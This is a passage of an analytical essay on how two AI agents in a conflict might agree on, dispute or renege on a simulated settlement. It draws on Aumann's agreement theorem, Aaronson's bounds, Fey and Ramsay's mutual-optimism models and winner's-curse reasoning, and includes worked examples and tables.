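Agents who agree can even start to disagree after hearing the same news. In another of Fey and Ramsay's examples, A can't tell states 2, 5 and 6 apart, and B can't tell states 2, 3 and 5 apart. At state 2, both put A's chance at 1/3. If both then learn that the state is not 3, A stays at 1/3 and B moves to 1/2. So a disagreement right after the verdict is no evidence that either side is irrational or that their priors differ.

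### Exchanging estimates

A and B can resolve their disagreement by telling each other their estimates. In the table, when the true state is 2 and there is no report from the simulation, A announces 1/2. B knows that A would have announced 0 in state 5, so it rules out that state. That leaves states 2 and 6, and B moves from 1/3 to 1/2. They now agree, although A has shared only its estimate and not the evidence behind it.

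If the report had already ruled out state 6, A would announce 1. B would again rule out state 5 and conclude that it was certain to lose.

Some disagreements take longer to resolve. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states. Suppose A wins in states 1 and 4, and the true state is 1. A can't tell 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. B recognises state 4 but can't tell 1, 2 and 3 apart. A's estimate that it will win is 1/2 and B's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's estimate without hearing it. They still disagree, because B can't be sure that A knows B's estimate. If the state were 3, A would think it might be 4, in which case B would be certain that A would win.

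A first announces 1/2. B learns nothing from this, because A's estimate would be 1/2 in any state. B replies with 1/3, so A learns that the state is not 4, where B would have given a different estimate. If the true state were 3, A would now know it and change its estimate to 0. Instead A repeats 1/2, so B rules out state 3 and moves to 1/2. Repeating an estimate may therefore give the other party new information, provided that party knows what would have changed the estimate.

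In 1982 the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that this procedure always ends in agreement if the number of states is finite. Each announcement either rules out some possibilities or changes nothing, and the agents can rule out possibilities only finitely many times. Once further announcements would change nothing, the agents' estimates are common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem the estimates are then equal.

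Exchanging estimates can settle a model dispute and still leave both sides with a poor forecast. Suppose B's forces use one of two radio channels and A has a jammer set to one of the same two channels, with all combinations equally likely. A wins if the channels match. Each side knows only its own setting, so both announce a 1/2 chance that A wins, and the exchange ends in agreement. If they had disclosed their settings, both would have known who would win.

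We can also test whether a dispute fits this picture, using a result that Aaronson takes from the economist Robin Hanson. An agent that has just announced its estimate should expect the other side's next estimate to equal its own on average. In Aaronson's example, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5 percent chance of arriving by 2050 and Alice gives them 90 percent. Once Alice has told Bob her figure, she should expect his new one to average 90 percent, rather than rise only to 10 or 15. Likewise, after A tells B that B's chance is 0.25, A should expect B's reply to average 0.25. If A can predict that B will reply with something like 0.40, at least one of the theorem's premises has failed.

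### How long agreement takes

A guarantee that the exchange ends is of little use if it might take a million years. Aaronson suspected at first that this was why honest people disagree, and then proved that the number of messages is not the obstacle. He asks for approximate agreement: with probability at least 1 − δ, the two estimates should differ by no more than ε. If A and B take turns announcing their current estimates, they reach this point after at most

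> 1 / (δε²)

messages. The number doesn't depend on how much each of them knows.

The proof tracks the average, over all states, of the square of an agent's estimate. This average rises as the agent learns. If an event has an even chance, an agent that knows nothing more always says 0.5, so its average square is 0.25. An agent that knows the outcome says 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so its average square is 0.5. As long as A's and B's estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average square by more than δε². The average can't exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

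For a settlement, the useful value of ε depends on how much the sides would lose by fighting. If each would lose 0.10 of the prize's value, some division suits both whenever their estimates are within 0.20 of each other. They need at most 500 messages to get that close with 95 percent probability. If the prize were ten times as valuable and the damage the same, they would have to come within 0.02, and the bound would rise to 50,000. Software agents could exchange either number of messages quickly. The messages can also be short. Aaronson shows that the number needed is of the same order if each agent says only whether its estimate is "high", "medium" or "low" relative to what an outside listener would expect.

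The probability in this guarantee comes from the agents' own prior. Aaronson warns that if the prior matches reality poorly, the true state may be one that both agents considered very unlikely, and it is then difficult to prove anything about how long they will take to agree. A war between AI systems could easily be such a case, because it would have few or no precedents.

Computation is a more serious obstacle. To interpret A's announcement, B has to work out in which states A would have made it. That is easy with six states, but 100 yes-or-no facts give about 10³⁰. Aaronson therefore considers agents that can only draw random samples of states and check the outcome in each. He adds a little noise to the messages so that a small error in an estimate doesn't drastically change what an agent says. These agents can imitate ideal reasoners so well that an observer with unlimited computing power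 could barely tell the difference. The amount of computation again doesn't depend on how much the agents know, but it grows very quickly with the precision required. Even agreeing to within 0.5 with a probability of one half could take more than 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ calls to the sampling and checking routines.

This figure is an upper limit and assumes that agents can't sample directly from the states that fit the conversation so far. Aaronson expected later work to improve on it. Still, he showed only that bounded agents can agree in principle.

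### Recent protocols for AI systems

Newer work tries to replace the ideal reasoners with something closer to real machines and people. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studies agreement among AI agents and humans who need not start from a common prior. In his protocol the participants exchange messages until a single prior would account for all their current beliefs. They then adopt that prior and continue as in Aaronson's procedure. For two agents and one question, the number of messages is at most of the order of

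> D + 1 / (ε²δ²),

where D is the number of possible states. The new term D makes a large difference, because with 100 yes-or-no facts it is about 10³⁰. Nayebi also finds that agents with limited computing power and noisy messages face a further slowdown that is exponential in D.

These are upper limits, and agreement might take much less communication than they suggest. For two agents and one question, Nayebi proves only that they need at least on the order of log(1/ε) bits, which doesn't grow with D. He also assumes that the participants want to cooperate and will switch to the shared prior when the protocol requires it. In a simulated settlement, an agent that is predicted to lose may refuse to switch if its own prior is more favorable to it.

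*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) instead aims to give algorithms that computers could run. In one of its settings, it uses a form of calibration tied to the decisions that depend on the forecasts. Calibration is a weaker requirement than ideal reasoning. An ideal reasoner with a correct prior is always calibrated, but a forecaster can be calibrated while ignoring much of what it knows. Ordinary machine-learning systems could therefore reach agreement this way, but A and B would still lack the long record of forecasts that calibration needs.

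A and B could also try to save effort by announcing only what they would do, with B saying "I would fight" instead of "0.45". *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) analyses a similar protocol, in which two agents tell each other which action they expect to be best. The agents can exchange arbitrarily many bits even when the problem needs little communication. The benefit of agreeing can also shrink exponentially as the problem requires more communication. This is a reason for A and B to state their probabilities and not just their intentions.

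### Almost common knowledge

Real agents may never be certain of every link in the infinite chain that common knowledge requires, but the theorem can allow for some uncertainty. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025) describes a version by Monderer and Samet, later refined by Neeman, that replaces knowledge with belief of degree at least *p*. Suppose an umpire sends the verdict to A and B in separate letters, each with a 95 percent chance of arriving. If both letters arrive, each side assigns a probability of 0.95 to the other having read the verdict, and the same probability applies at every later link in the chain. The verdict is then a matter of *common p-belief*, with *p* equal to 0.95.

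If agents with a common prior have common *p*-belief about each other's posteriors, those posteriors differ by at most 1 − *p*. When *p* is 0.80, A and B can be at most 0.20 apart, which is just close enough for some division to suit both if their combined losses from conflict would be 0.20. If those losses would be only 0.02, *p* would have to be at least 0.98. Small doubts about whether a message got through therefore don't threaten a settlement unless the stakes are very large compared with the losses.

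### Doubts about the other side's reasoning

A larger doubt is whether the other side reasons well. When A announced 1/2 in the six-state example, B ruled out state 5 because a rational A would have said 0 there. So B needs to know how A forms its estimates as well as what they are. The theorem assumes it is common knowledge what each agent's partition is and that both agents update by Bayes' rule.

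The philosopher Harvey Lederman objected in 2015 that people with a common prior can agree to disagree if they lack this common knowledge. To see how, suppose in the six-state example that A is rational, but B initially thinks there is a 90 percent chance that A is a stubborn agent that believes 1/2 whatever it sees. A announces 1/2 at state 2. A rational A would not have said this in state 5, but a stubborn one would, so B can reduce the weight of state 5 by only a tenth. B's estimate of A's chance of winning rises from 0.33 to 0.34. B announces this, A stays at 1/2, and further announcements change neither estimate. Both are rational, they have the same prior, and their different estimates are common knowledge.

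AI agents might be able to remove such doubts more easily than people can. If they can read each other's source code, as Macé and colleagues suppose, B could check that A isn't stubborn. B would still have to understand the code, and a program that seems to reason well may update badly on rare evidence. Two copies of the same system would have the least to check about each other.

### When an agent gains by overstating its confidence

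Aumann's theorem concerns what agents believe, but agents in conflict have reasons to misreport their beliefs. Suppose A and B will divide the stakes according to the estimates they announce. In state 5, A is certain to lose. If it admits this, it can expect almost nothing, but if it announces 1/2, it may get a large share. B knows this, so when it hears 1/2 it can't rule out state 5, and its estimate stays at 1/3. An honest A in state 2 also announces 1/2 but can't prove that it is being honest. Fearon found the same problem with threats that a bluffer can make as easily as someone who means them.

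B has a similar incentive. Even if A convinces it, B can keep announcing 1/3 in the hope of better terms. The dispute then continues in public although the two sides privately agree. Nayebi models concealed intentions only in a basic way, by adding noise to the messages. Random noise averages out over a long exchange, but a bluffing agent's misstatements do not, because they always favor that agent.

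A might be able to read B's estimate from B's source code instead of taking B's word for it. But if B's estimate is higher than the verdict because B knows of a flaw in A's software, seeing the number alone could prompt A to look for the flaw and fix it. Unless the agreement protects B against that, B is better off disputing the verdict without explaining why.

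## Whether a disputed verdict leads to fighting

A and B can disagree about a verdict and still carry out the settlement. Aumann's theorem covers only what they may believe, and a decision to fight also depends on what each side learns from the other's behavior. If A is prepared to fight, it probably knows something good about its own forces, which B should take into account. The political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay found that such inferences prevent war if both sides must choose it, but can make war more likely if one side can start it alone.

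### When both sides must choose to fight

*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) introduces the idea with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own. They then announce simultaneously whether they want to play. If both do, the player with the higher number gains 1 and the other loses 1, while a tie scores 0 for both. Each player also loses a small amount, less than 1/6, whatever the result. If either declines to play, nobody gains or loses anything.

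Suppose Alice rolls a 4. She beats three of Bob's six possible rolls and loses to two, so it seems she should play. By the same reasoning, Bob should play with a 4, 5 or 6 and decline with anything lower. But if Bob plays only with a 4 or more, Alice can at best tie with a 4. She should therefore decline with a 4, and so should Bob. Each now plays only with a 5 or a 6, so a 5 can at best tie too, and they should decline with it. If both play only with a 6, every game is a tie and playing leaves both worse off. So neither plays, whatever they roll.

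Alice with a 6 and Bob with a 5 each think they would probably beat the other. They still don't play, because if either were willing to, the other would become less confident of winning.

Fey and Ramsay prove that the same thing happens in a large class of conflicts:

> Suppose that A and B have a common prior, that war is a public event, and that either of them can obtain a settlement instead of fighting. Then there is no equilibrium in which they go to war.

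The settlement can give each side a different share in different states of the world, but the shares must not depend on which side asked to settle. Fighting must always cost something. The proof uses the same kind of averaging as Aumann's:

1. Let W be the set of states in which A and B fight. Either could have settled instead, so whenever they fight, each expects at least as much from war, after paying for it, as from its share.
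2. Both sides know when a war is happening, so W consists of whole groups from A's information partition, and also of whole groups from B's.
3. Averaging over A's groups, A's chance of winning within W is at least its average share plus its average cost. The same is true of B.
4. Add the two inequalities. The chances of winning sum to 1 and so do the shares, so 1 would have to be at least 1 plus the costs. This is impossible, so W is empty.

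Fey and Ramsay also illustrate the result with a hot line between two countries. If it is common knowledge that the countries are about to fight, and they can still talk, at least one will want to call with an offer the other will accept.

### Agents that ignore bad news

A side that dislikes a verdict might not reason this carefully. Suppose B accepts the simulation when the news is good and dismisses it as flawed when the news is bad. If the state is favorable, B knows that it is, but if the state is unfavorable, B still considers both states possible. A rational B would infer from the absence of good news that the state is unfavorable.

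Fey and Ramsay show that their theorem still holds under this sort of bias. They require only that an agent never rules out the true state and that its groups of states are *nested*, meaning that any two groups either don't overlap or one lies inside the other. The B that dismisses bad news meets both conditions, because its "good" group lies inside its "good or bad" group. If such a B fights after bad news, it must expect fighting to be worthwhile on average across the larger group. The largest groups don't overlap, so the averaging in the proof still works.

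The theorem fails if an agent can rule out the truth. If B is bound to lose but has convinced itself that it can't, it may fight an A that correctly expects to win. The theorem can also fail without nesting. In one example, there are four states, with prior probabilities of 1/4, 3/8, 1/4 and 1/8. A wins in states 2 and 4, and B wins in states 1 and 3. B can tell only whether the state is 4. A recognises states 2 and 4, but in state 1 it thinks the state is 1 or 2, and in state 3 it thinks the state is 2 or 3.

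In each of the two states where A would lose, it therefore rules out the other but still considers state 2, where it would win, possible. A thus counts state 2 twice. In state 1, A puts its chance of winning at 3/5, while B puts its own at 4/7. These sum to about 1.17, so if fighting does little enough damage, both can prefer it to the same settlement. If A in state 3 considered all of the first three states possible, it would put its chance at 3/7, and the theorem would apply again.

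This is a fairly forgiving standard. A side can be inattentive, or refuse to hear what it doesn't like, without starting a war that both sides must choose. (Fey and Ramsay also show that agents with these biases are equivalent to rational agents with different priors, which a later section takes up.)

### When one side can start the war alone

Either side can renege on a simulated settlement without the other's consent. If B refuses to hand over A's share and attacks, A can't restore peace by declining to fight. The theorem therefore gives A and B little protection unless their agreement somehow lets a side that wants the settlement insist on it.

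The dice game shows how much this matters. Suppose either player can force the other to play, a version Fey and Ramsay don't consider. Alice's choice then affects the outcome only if Bob declines, because otherwise they play anyway. Say both force a game with a 4 or more. If Bob declines, he must have a 3 or less, so Alice should also force a game with a 3, since she can't lose. But if both force a game with a 3 or more, a player who declines has at most a 2, so a player with a 2 should force a game as well. Only a player with a 1 declines. They therefore play in 35 cases out of 36, whereas they never play if both must agree.

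In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) describe the same unravelling between states. In a simple case of their model, each side's strength is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and its chance of winning is 0.5 plus half its lead in strength. The stakes are already divided evenly, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.10. A side that considered only its own strength would attack if that strength were above 0.70. But attacking changes the outcome only if the other side holds back, in which case the other side is probably weak. When both sides take this into account, the threshold falls to 0.40 and the probability of war rises from 51 to 84 percent.

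Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, give a general condition for war when either side can start one. They use the idea of a *type*, which is everything a side privately knows that bears on the war. A type is optimistic, as before, if that information alone makes fighting look better than the settlement. The two sides face a settlement whose terms neither can change, and have a common prior. Then:

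> War has a positive probability in every pure-strategy equilibrium if and only if some type of some side is optimistic.

Peace is a pure-strategy equilibrium (one in which neither side randomises) exactly when no type is optimistic. If an optimistic type exists and nobody ever fights, that type would gain by attacking, so peace can't be an equilibrium. If no type is optimistic and everyone expects everyone else to keep the settlement, no type gains by attacking, so peace is an equilibrium.

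One optimistic type is enough, even if the other side is always pessimistic. But the theorem is consistent with some optimistic types not fighting and some pessimistic types fighting, and Fey and Ramsay give an example of each.

#### Optimistic sides that keep the peace

In the first example, two sides have worked on a new weapon, and each side is one of three types. An *offensive* type can attack with the weapon. A *defensive* type can't, but has effective protection against it. An *unprepared* type has neither capability. Each side knows its own type and thinks the other is equally likely to be any of the three. The table shows a side's chance of winning.

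| Side's own type | Against offensive | Against defensive | Against unprepared | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Defensive | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Unprepared | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

The settlement gives each side half the stakes, and fighting costs each side less than 1/15 of the stakes. Offensive and defensive types are both optimistic because their average chance of winning exceeds one half by 1/15.

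In the game's only equilibrium, offensive types attack and the others don't. A defensive type is optimistic because it has a 0.70 chance of winning against an offensive rival. But an offensive rival will attack anyway, so the defensive type's choice matters only against defensive and unprepared rivals, and its chance against them is just 0.50. An offensive type's choice also matters only against those rivals, but its chance against them averages 0.60.

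War breaks out whenever at least one side is offensive, as in five of the nine possible pairs of types. In two of those five, the other side is unprepared and not at all optimistic. Two defensive sides are both optimistic but remain at peace. Fey and Ramsay also prove that in any pure-strategy equilibrium involving war, war sometimes occurs without mutual optimism. This remains true for agents that ignore bad news in the way described earlier.

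The example also shows that the earlier test for whether B will keep to a verdict should use the belief B would hold if it knew that A was going to comply. B might put its chance of winning at 0.45 overall but at only 0.38 against an A that complies. If it would lose 0.10 by fighting, it then has no reason to attack rather than accept a share of 0.30. But if A's compliance suggests that A has no secret weapon, B may become more willing to fight.

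#### Pessimistic sides that fight

In Fey and Ramsay's second example, no type is optimistic. Each side is one of three equally likely types, two of them sound and one vulnerable. A sound side beats a vulnerable one with probability 0.65, and all other wars are even. A sound side's chance of winning therefore averages 0.55, and a vulnerable side's averages 0.40. The settlement again gives each side half, and fighting costs between 0.05 and 0.15.

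Peace is an equilibrium here, as the theorem implies. In a second equilibrium, both sound types attack and the vulnerable type doesn't. A sound side expects any sound rival to attack regardless, so its own decision matters only against a vulnerable rival. It would beat that rival with probability 0.65, which makes attacking worthwhile. There is peace only if both sides are vulnerable, so the probability of war is 8/9.

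Both sides do worse in this equilibrium than under the settlement, which would give them 0.50 each. If fighting costs 0.10, a sound side can expect 0.45 and a vulnerable side about 0.33. They fight because each expects the other to, so a verdict could fail even if neither side thought it unfair enough to fight over. Signing an agreement might help by giving both sides a reason to expect compliance, but the model doesn't show that it would.

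### What the simulator has to know

Fey and Ramsay don't discuss simulated settlements, but their theorem implies that neither side can be optimistic if the simulator knows everything that A and B privately know and gives each side a share equal to its chance of winning given all that information.

B may not know its true chance of winning, because it may not know A's type. But B's share will match that chance, whatever it turns out to be. B's expected share therefore equals its expected chance of winning, and fighting would give it the same amount minus the cost. This is still true after B reads the verdict, because if its share is 0.30, its chance is 0.30, whatever else it can infer about A.

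A fully informed verdict also rules out most wars between pessimists. In the example with the vulnerable type, a sound side attacked because it expected to gain against a rival that held back. Under a fully informed verdict, that rival would already owe it a share of 0.65. If there is any chance the other side will comply, complying is better than attacking. The only remaining war is one where both sides always attack because each is certain the other will.

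Even if the verdict is imperfect, neither side gains by attacking a rival that complies, as long as the verdict never differs from a side's true chance of winning by more than that side would lose from the fighting itself. This is the same tolerance as before, but the error is now measured from the true chance given everything both sides know, rather than from one side's belief.

#### A simulator with a blind spot

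Suppose the simulator in the new weapon example can detect whether a side has worked on the weapon but not whether the result was offensive or defensive. When such a side faces an unprepared one, its true chance of winning is either 0.90 or 0.50, and the simulator assigns it the midpoint, 0.70.

If the side is in fact offensive, it knows its own type and can infer from the verdict of 0.70 that its rival is unprepared, so it knows that its chance of winning is 0.90. With a cost of fighting below 1/15, it values fighting at more than 0.83, so it reneges even though it was the predicted winner. It would keep to the agreement only if its cost of fighting were at least 0.20.

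The unprepared side then has a reason to renege too. Its share of 0.30 is fair on average, since its chance of winning is 0.10 against an offensive rival and 0.50 against a defensive one. But it expects an offensive rival to attack anyway, so its choice matters only against a defensive one. In that case, fighting for a 0.50 chance of winning is clearly better than accepting 0.30. War is now certain, whichever type the rival is.

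The table compares using this simulator with splitting the stakes evenly without a simulation. It leaves out the possibility that both sides attack only because each is certain the other will.

| Pair of types | True chances | Result of an even split | Partly blind verdict | Result of that verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive, offensive | 0.50 / 0.50 | war | 0.50 / 0.50 | peace |
| Offensive, defensive | 0.30 / 0.70 | war | 0.50 / 0.50 | war |
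| Offensive, unprepared | 0.90 / 0.10 | war | 0.70 / 0.30 | war |
| Defensive, defensive | 0.50 / 0.50 | peace | 0.50 / 0.50 | war |
| Defensive, unprepared | 0.50 / 0.50 | peace | 0.70 / 0.30 | war |
| Unprepared, unprepared | 0.50 / 0.50 | peace | 0.50 / 0.50 | peace |

Each mixed pair can arise in two ways, depending on which side is which. An even split therefore leads to war in five of the nine cases, and the partly blind simulator's verdict leads to war in seven. A fully informed verdict would prevent war in all nine.

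A little information can do harm because each side learns something about its rival from the verdict, but the shares still don't match the odds. Before the verdict, two defensive sides held back because each thought its rival might be unprepared, in which case it would have no advantage, and because each expected an offensive rival to attack first. The verdict rules out an unprepared rival, and an offensive side no longer attacks once it knows that its rival isn't unprepared. Each defensive side therefore attacks, hoping that its rival is offensive.

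Other gaps in the simulator's knowledge do less damage. If it could recognise an offensive type but not tell a defensive type from an unprepared one, war would break out in only four cases, because two offensive sides would recognise each other and settle. These results come from one invented game, so they show only that a partly informed simulation can be worse than none. But the general problem is known. Baliga and Sjöström note that negotiations can reveal information that gives a side a reason to attack, and that a mediator can sometimes prevent this by concealing part of what it has learned.

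#### Getting the information

A side that gains by overstating its strength may not tell the simulator the truth. Baliga and Sjöström show that if each side can refuse to negotiate and fight instead, this incentive can make some risk of war unavoidable, however the sides negotiate and even if they can sign binding treaties.

Suppose B's chance of winning is 0.70 if it is strong and 0.30 if it is weak, and A thinks there is a one in four chance that B is strong. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.10. To rule out war, a settlement would have to give B at least 0.60, because a strong B can expect that much from fighting. A weak B could get the same 0.60 by pretending to be strong. A would then be left with 0.40, less than the 0.50 it can expect from fighting. The only way to discourage a weak B from pretending is to make a claim of strength risky. By Baliga and Sjöström's formula, the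 probability of war here is at least 10 percent.

A simulator can avoid this limit if it checks B's strength directly, for example by reading B's source code. If it relies on what B reports, the limit applies because the simulation is just another way of negotiating.

Knowing all the facts about both armies may not be enough either. In a footnote, Baliga and Sjöström consider two sides that know the same facts but disagree about how those facts determine who wins. Before the First World War, British leaders relied on their country's financial strength, while German leaders relied on superior military technology and strategy. Baliga and Sjöström suggest treating each side's view of which factor matters more as a private signal, which makes a model dispute another case of private information about strength. To give a fully informed verdict in this sense, the simulator would need B's evidence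 about how wars work as well as an accurate count of B's ships.

### Whether mutual optimism explains war

Fey and Ramsay concluded from their first theorem that mutual optimism isn't a valid explanation of war between rational opponents. Two other political scientists, Slantchev and Tarar, disagree in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011). They accept the mathematics but object that, in the theorem, one side can impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight.

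Slantchev and Tarar conclude that Fey and Ramsay's first model can't be used to determine whether optimism causes war. They give an example with no uncertainty. A and B have even chances of winning and each would lose 0.25 by fighting, so war is worth 0.25 to each. The settlement gives A 0.80 and B 0.20. B would rather fight, but in this model it can't, because A chooses to settle. The peace therefore has nothing to do with beliefs or information.

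They make a similar argument against the hot line. Suppose A is happy with the current division and B isn't. In each round A makes an offer, and if B rejects it, A can either let war begin or go on talking. War never happens in any equilibrium, but A never concedes anything, because it can keep what it has by talking forever. An agreement that let either side veto a war could leave B in the same position, with a verdict in its favor and no way to make A honor it.

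In the *Online Appendix for "Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War"* (2010), Slantchev and Tarar show that the theorem also depends on the settlement being the same whoever asks for it. If a side gains even slightly by standing firm until the other gives in, war becomes possible again, though it is also rare. Suppose A would gain an extra 0.01 if B gave in first, and that fighting a B that stands firm would leave A 0.30 worse off than settling. A will take the risk only if it thinks the chance of meeting such a B is below about 3 percent, and that chance is then also the probability of war.

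Slantchev and Tarar prefer a model in which A makes a single offer and B either accepts it or fights. Suppose B is either strong, with a 0.70 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.30 chance, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.10. A can offer 0.60, which both types accept, or 0.20, which only a weak B accepts. A does better with the low offer if it thinks the probability that B is strong is below two thirds. Slantchev and Tarar call A optimistic in that case, and call B optimistic if it is strong. Under these definitions, war breaks out exactly when both sides are optimistic.

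Fey and Ramsay reply that this is true by definition, because Slantchev and Tarar set the threshold for A's optimism at the point where A starts making risky offers. They add that B knows the true odds in this model, so calling B optimistic makes little sense. They also change the model by giving A a small chance of being slightly stronger or weaker than B expects. Under a standard restriction on what B may infer from unexpected offers, war and mutual optimism then no longer coincide exactly, because a weak B sometimes fights too.

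The criticism of the definition is fair, but the modified model weakens Slantchev and Tarar's account less than Fey and Ramsay suggest. They acknowledge that the probability of a weak B fighting goes to zero as its uncertainty about A does, so the account is still almost right if B is almost certain of the odds. Fey and Ramsay have a stronger case when both sides are seriously uncertain. They analyse a version in which each side is equally likely to be strong or weak, and find that if the losses from fighting are small enough, a strong B rejects every offer, including those from a weak A. War then occurs between sides whose expectations were compatible.

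Fey and Ramsay still disagree with Slantchev and Tarar about what "mutual optimism" means and which games can test it. For a simulated settlement, what A can do after B objects matters more. If the shares are final, Fey and Ramsay's second model fits, and one optimistic side is enough to put the settlement at risk. If A can improve its offer, the situation is closer to the one Slantchev and Tarar describe, and the outcome depends on whether A believes the objection.

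Suppose the verdict gives B 0.30 and B says that its real chance is 0.45. If B is telling the truth, fighting is worth 0.35 to B, and A could keep the peace by giving up another 0.05. If B is bluffing, it will eventually accept 0.30. A gets 0.65 if it raises its offer. If A refuses, it gets 0.70 from a bluffing B but only 0.45 from a war with a sincere one. A therefore does better to refuse if it thinks the chance that B is sincere is below 20 percent. If A is this skeptical and B is sincere, they fight, although a somewhat larger share for B would have left both better off.

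## Why the predicted loser is the likeliest to reject the model

When B says that its verdict is too low, A has to judge whether B is sincere and whether B is right. Knowing which verdicts a side tends to reject helps A do this. The predicted loser is usually the side that objects, partly for reasons unrelated to resentment at losing. It isn't always disappointed by the verdict, since it may have expected even less.

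### Errors in both estimates

Suppose B has its own estimate of its chance of winning, and both this estimate and the verdict differ from the true chance by random amounts. The two errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10, so each number is within 0.10 of the true chance about two thirds of the time. Fighting again reduces each side's payoff by 0.10.

If B trusts only its own estimate, it rejects the verdict whenever the estimate is more than 0.10 higher than the verdict. The difference between the two numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so B rejects about 24 percent of the time. The average gap in those cases is about 0.18. Because the two numbers are equally reliable, on average half of that gap comes from B's estimate being too high and half from the verdict being too low.

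B's complaint is therefore half right, but that isn't enough to make fighting worthwhile. When B rejects, it expects to gain 0.08 on average by fighting (the gap of 0.18 minus the 0.10 lost by fighting). Its true chance is only about 0.09 above the verdict, so it loses about 0.01.

B does better if it averages its estimate with the verdict. It then rejects only when its original estimate is more than 0.20 above the verdict, which happens about 8 percent of the time. In those cases the gap averages 0.26, and B's true chance of winning is about 0.13 above the verdict, which is also what B believes after averaging. B gains 0.03 by fighting, as it expected. Averaging removes two thirds of the rejections and leaves those where B has a good case.

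These figures assume independent errors. If B and the simulator learned about war from the same records, their errors will overlap and they will disagree less. With a correlation of one half between their errors, a B that trusts only itself rejects 16 percent of the time. The settlement is less likely to be rejected, but only because B and the simulator more often make the same mistakes.

Economists call a similar effect in auctions the *winner's curse*. If several companies bid for an oil field that would be worth the same to any of them, the highest bidder is probably the one that overestimated its value most, and it may pay too much. Likewise, B fights only when its estimate is high compared with the verdict, which is when the estimate is most likely to be too high. A careful bidder corrects for this by bidding less than its estimate, and B can correct for it by averaging. Fey and Ramsay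 compare their own argument, about what a side should infer from its opponent's choice, to the winner's curse.

The comparison with the winner's curse has limits. The curse gets worse as more bidders join, because the winner is then the most optimistic of a larger group, but B compares its estimate with only one other number. B also sees the verdict before it decides, while a bidder in a sealed auction has to guess how low the other estimates are, so B has less excuse for making the same mistake.

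This calculation does not depend on which side the simulation favors. A, with a true chance of winning of 0.70, rejects the simulation as often as B, with a true chance of 0.30. If errors are the only cause of rejection, the side that rejects is the one that did worse in the simulation than it expected, which may be the predicted winner.

### Why a low verdict is often too low

So far the true chance has been fixed and the verdict has varied around it, but A and B see the verdict and have to work out the true chance. If very uneven wars are rare, a very uneven verdict is more likely to exaggerate the imbalance than to understate it.

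Suppose that over all the conflicts that agents like these might simulate, a side's true chance of winning averages 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The verdict's error has the same standard deviation as before. A verdict of 0.30 could come from a true chance of 0.40 and an error of ten points downward, or from a true chance of 0.20 and an error of ten points upward. The two errors are equally likely, but a true chance of 0.40 is about 55 times as common as one of 0.20. The best estimate is

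> usual chance + *w* × (verdict − usual chance),

where *w* is the variance of the true chances divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the verdict's errors. Here *w* is one half, so a verdict of 0.30 implies a chance of 0.40. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

The predicted loser is then right to object. If each side loses 0.05 by fighting, war is worth 0.35 to B and the settlement only 0.30, so B reneges. But A can do the same calculation, which puts its own chance of winning at 0.60 instead of 0.70, so war is worth 0.55 to A. Any division that gives B between 0.35 and 0.45 is better for both than fighting, and the corrected split of 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B is in the middle of that range. A would prefer to keep 0.70, but it can't expect to, because B would rather fight than accept 0.30.

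This effect does make the predicted loser more likely to reject the verdict. The table shows how often a side rejects its verdict when fighting costs 0.10. A side that "weighs everything" combines its own estimate, the verdict and the usual chance in the best way.

| Verdict for the side | Trusts only its own estimate | Weighs everything | Weighs everything, with a corrected split |
|---|---|---|---|
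| 0.30 | 50% | 50% | 0.7% |
| 0.50 | 21% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.70 | 5% | almost never | 0.7% |

A side with a verdict of 0.30 that trusts only its own estimate is ten times as likely to reject as one with 0.70, although neither is biased. Better reasoning makes the contrast sharper, because it teaches the predicted winner that it has been lucky. Correcting the split removes the contrast altogether and nearly all the rejections with it. (Sides that trust only their own estimates would still reject a corrected split 21 percent of the time, whatever their verdict.)

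This correction is right only if the simulator hasn't already made it. If the simulator is calibrated and B raises 0.30 to 0.40, B is correcting twice. B would have to know how the simulator arrives at its probabilities before using this argument.

B would also have to know the usual chance. Companies that run many experiments can estimate such figures from their own records. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method used on experiments at Meta. Companies tend to launch changes whose measured effects came out too high, and the method pulls those estimates back by an amount that depends on the experiment. Two AI agents facing their first war have no comparable record. If sides in B's position usually had a chance of 0.20, the same formula would turn the verdict of 0.30 into 0.25, and A would have a complaint instead of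 B.

### Looking harder for faults

Even if the verdict was fair, B has more reason than A to examine it afterwards. B gains if it finds a fault that made its share too small, while A has what it wants and would rather leave the model alone. If both have limited computing time, B will spend more of it checking the simulation and will concentrate on the assumptions that hurt it.

People do something similar without planning to. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, asked 54 students to rate 14 short arguments, one for and one against each of seven positions they already had views on, such as abolishing the death penalty. The students took longer over arguments that conflicted with their views, thought of more objections to them, and judged them weaker. Edwards and Smith's explanation is that people accept an argument that fits their beliefs with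 little examination, but deliberately search their memory for material against one that conflicts with them.

In this explanation, a conflict with prior belief triggers the scrutiny. Edwards and Smith leave open whether a wish to reject the argument also plays a part. If the conflict with belief is enough, an A that expected 0.90 and got 0.70 would examine the model as thoroughly as a disappointed B. The predicted loser is more likely to criticize the model only to the extent that it is more surprised than the other side or also cares about the size of its share.

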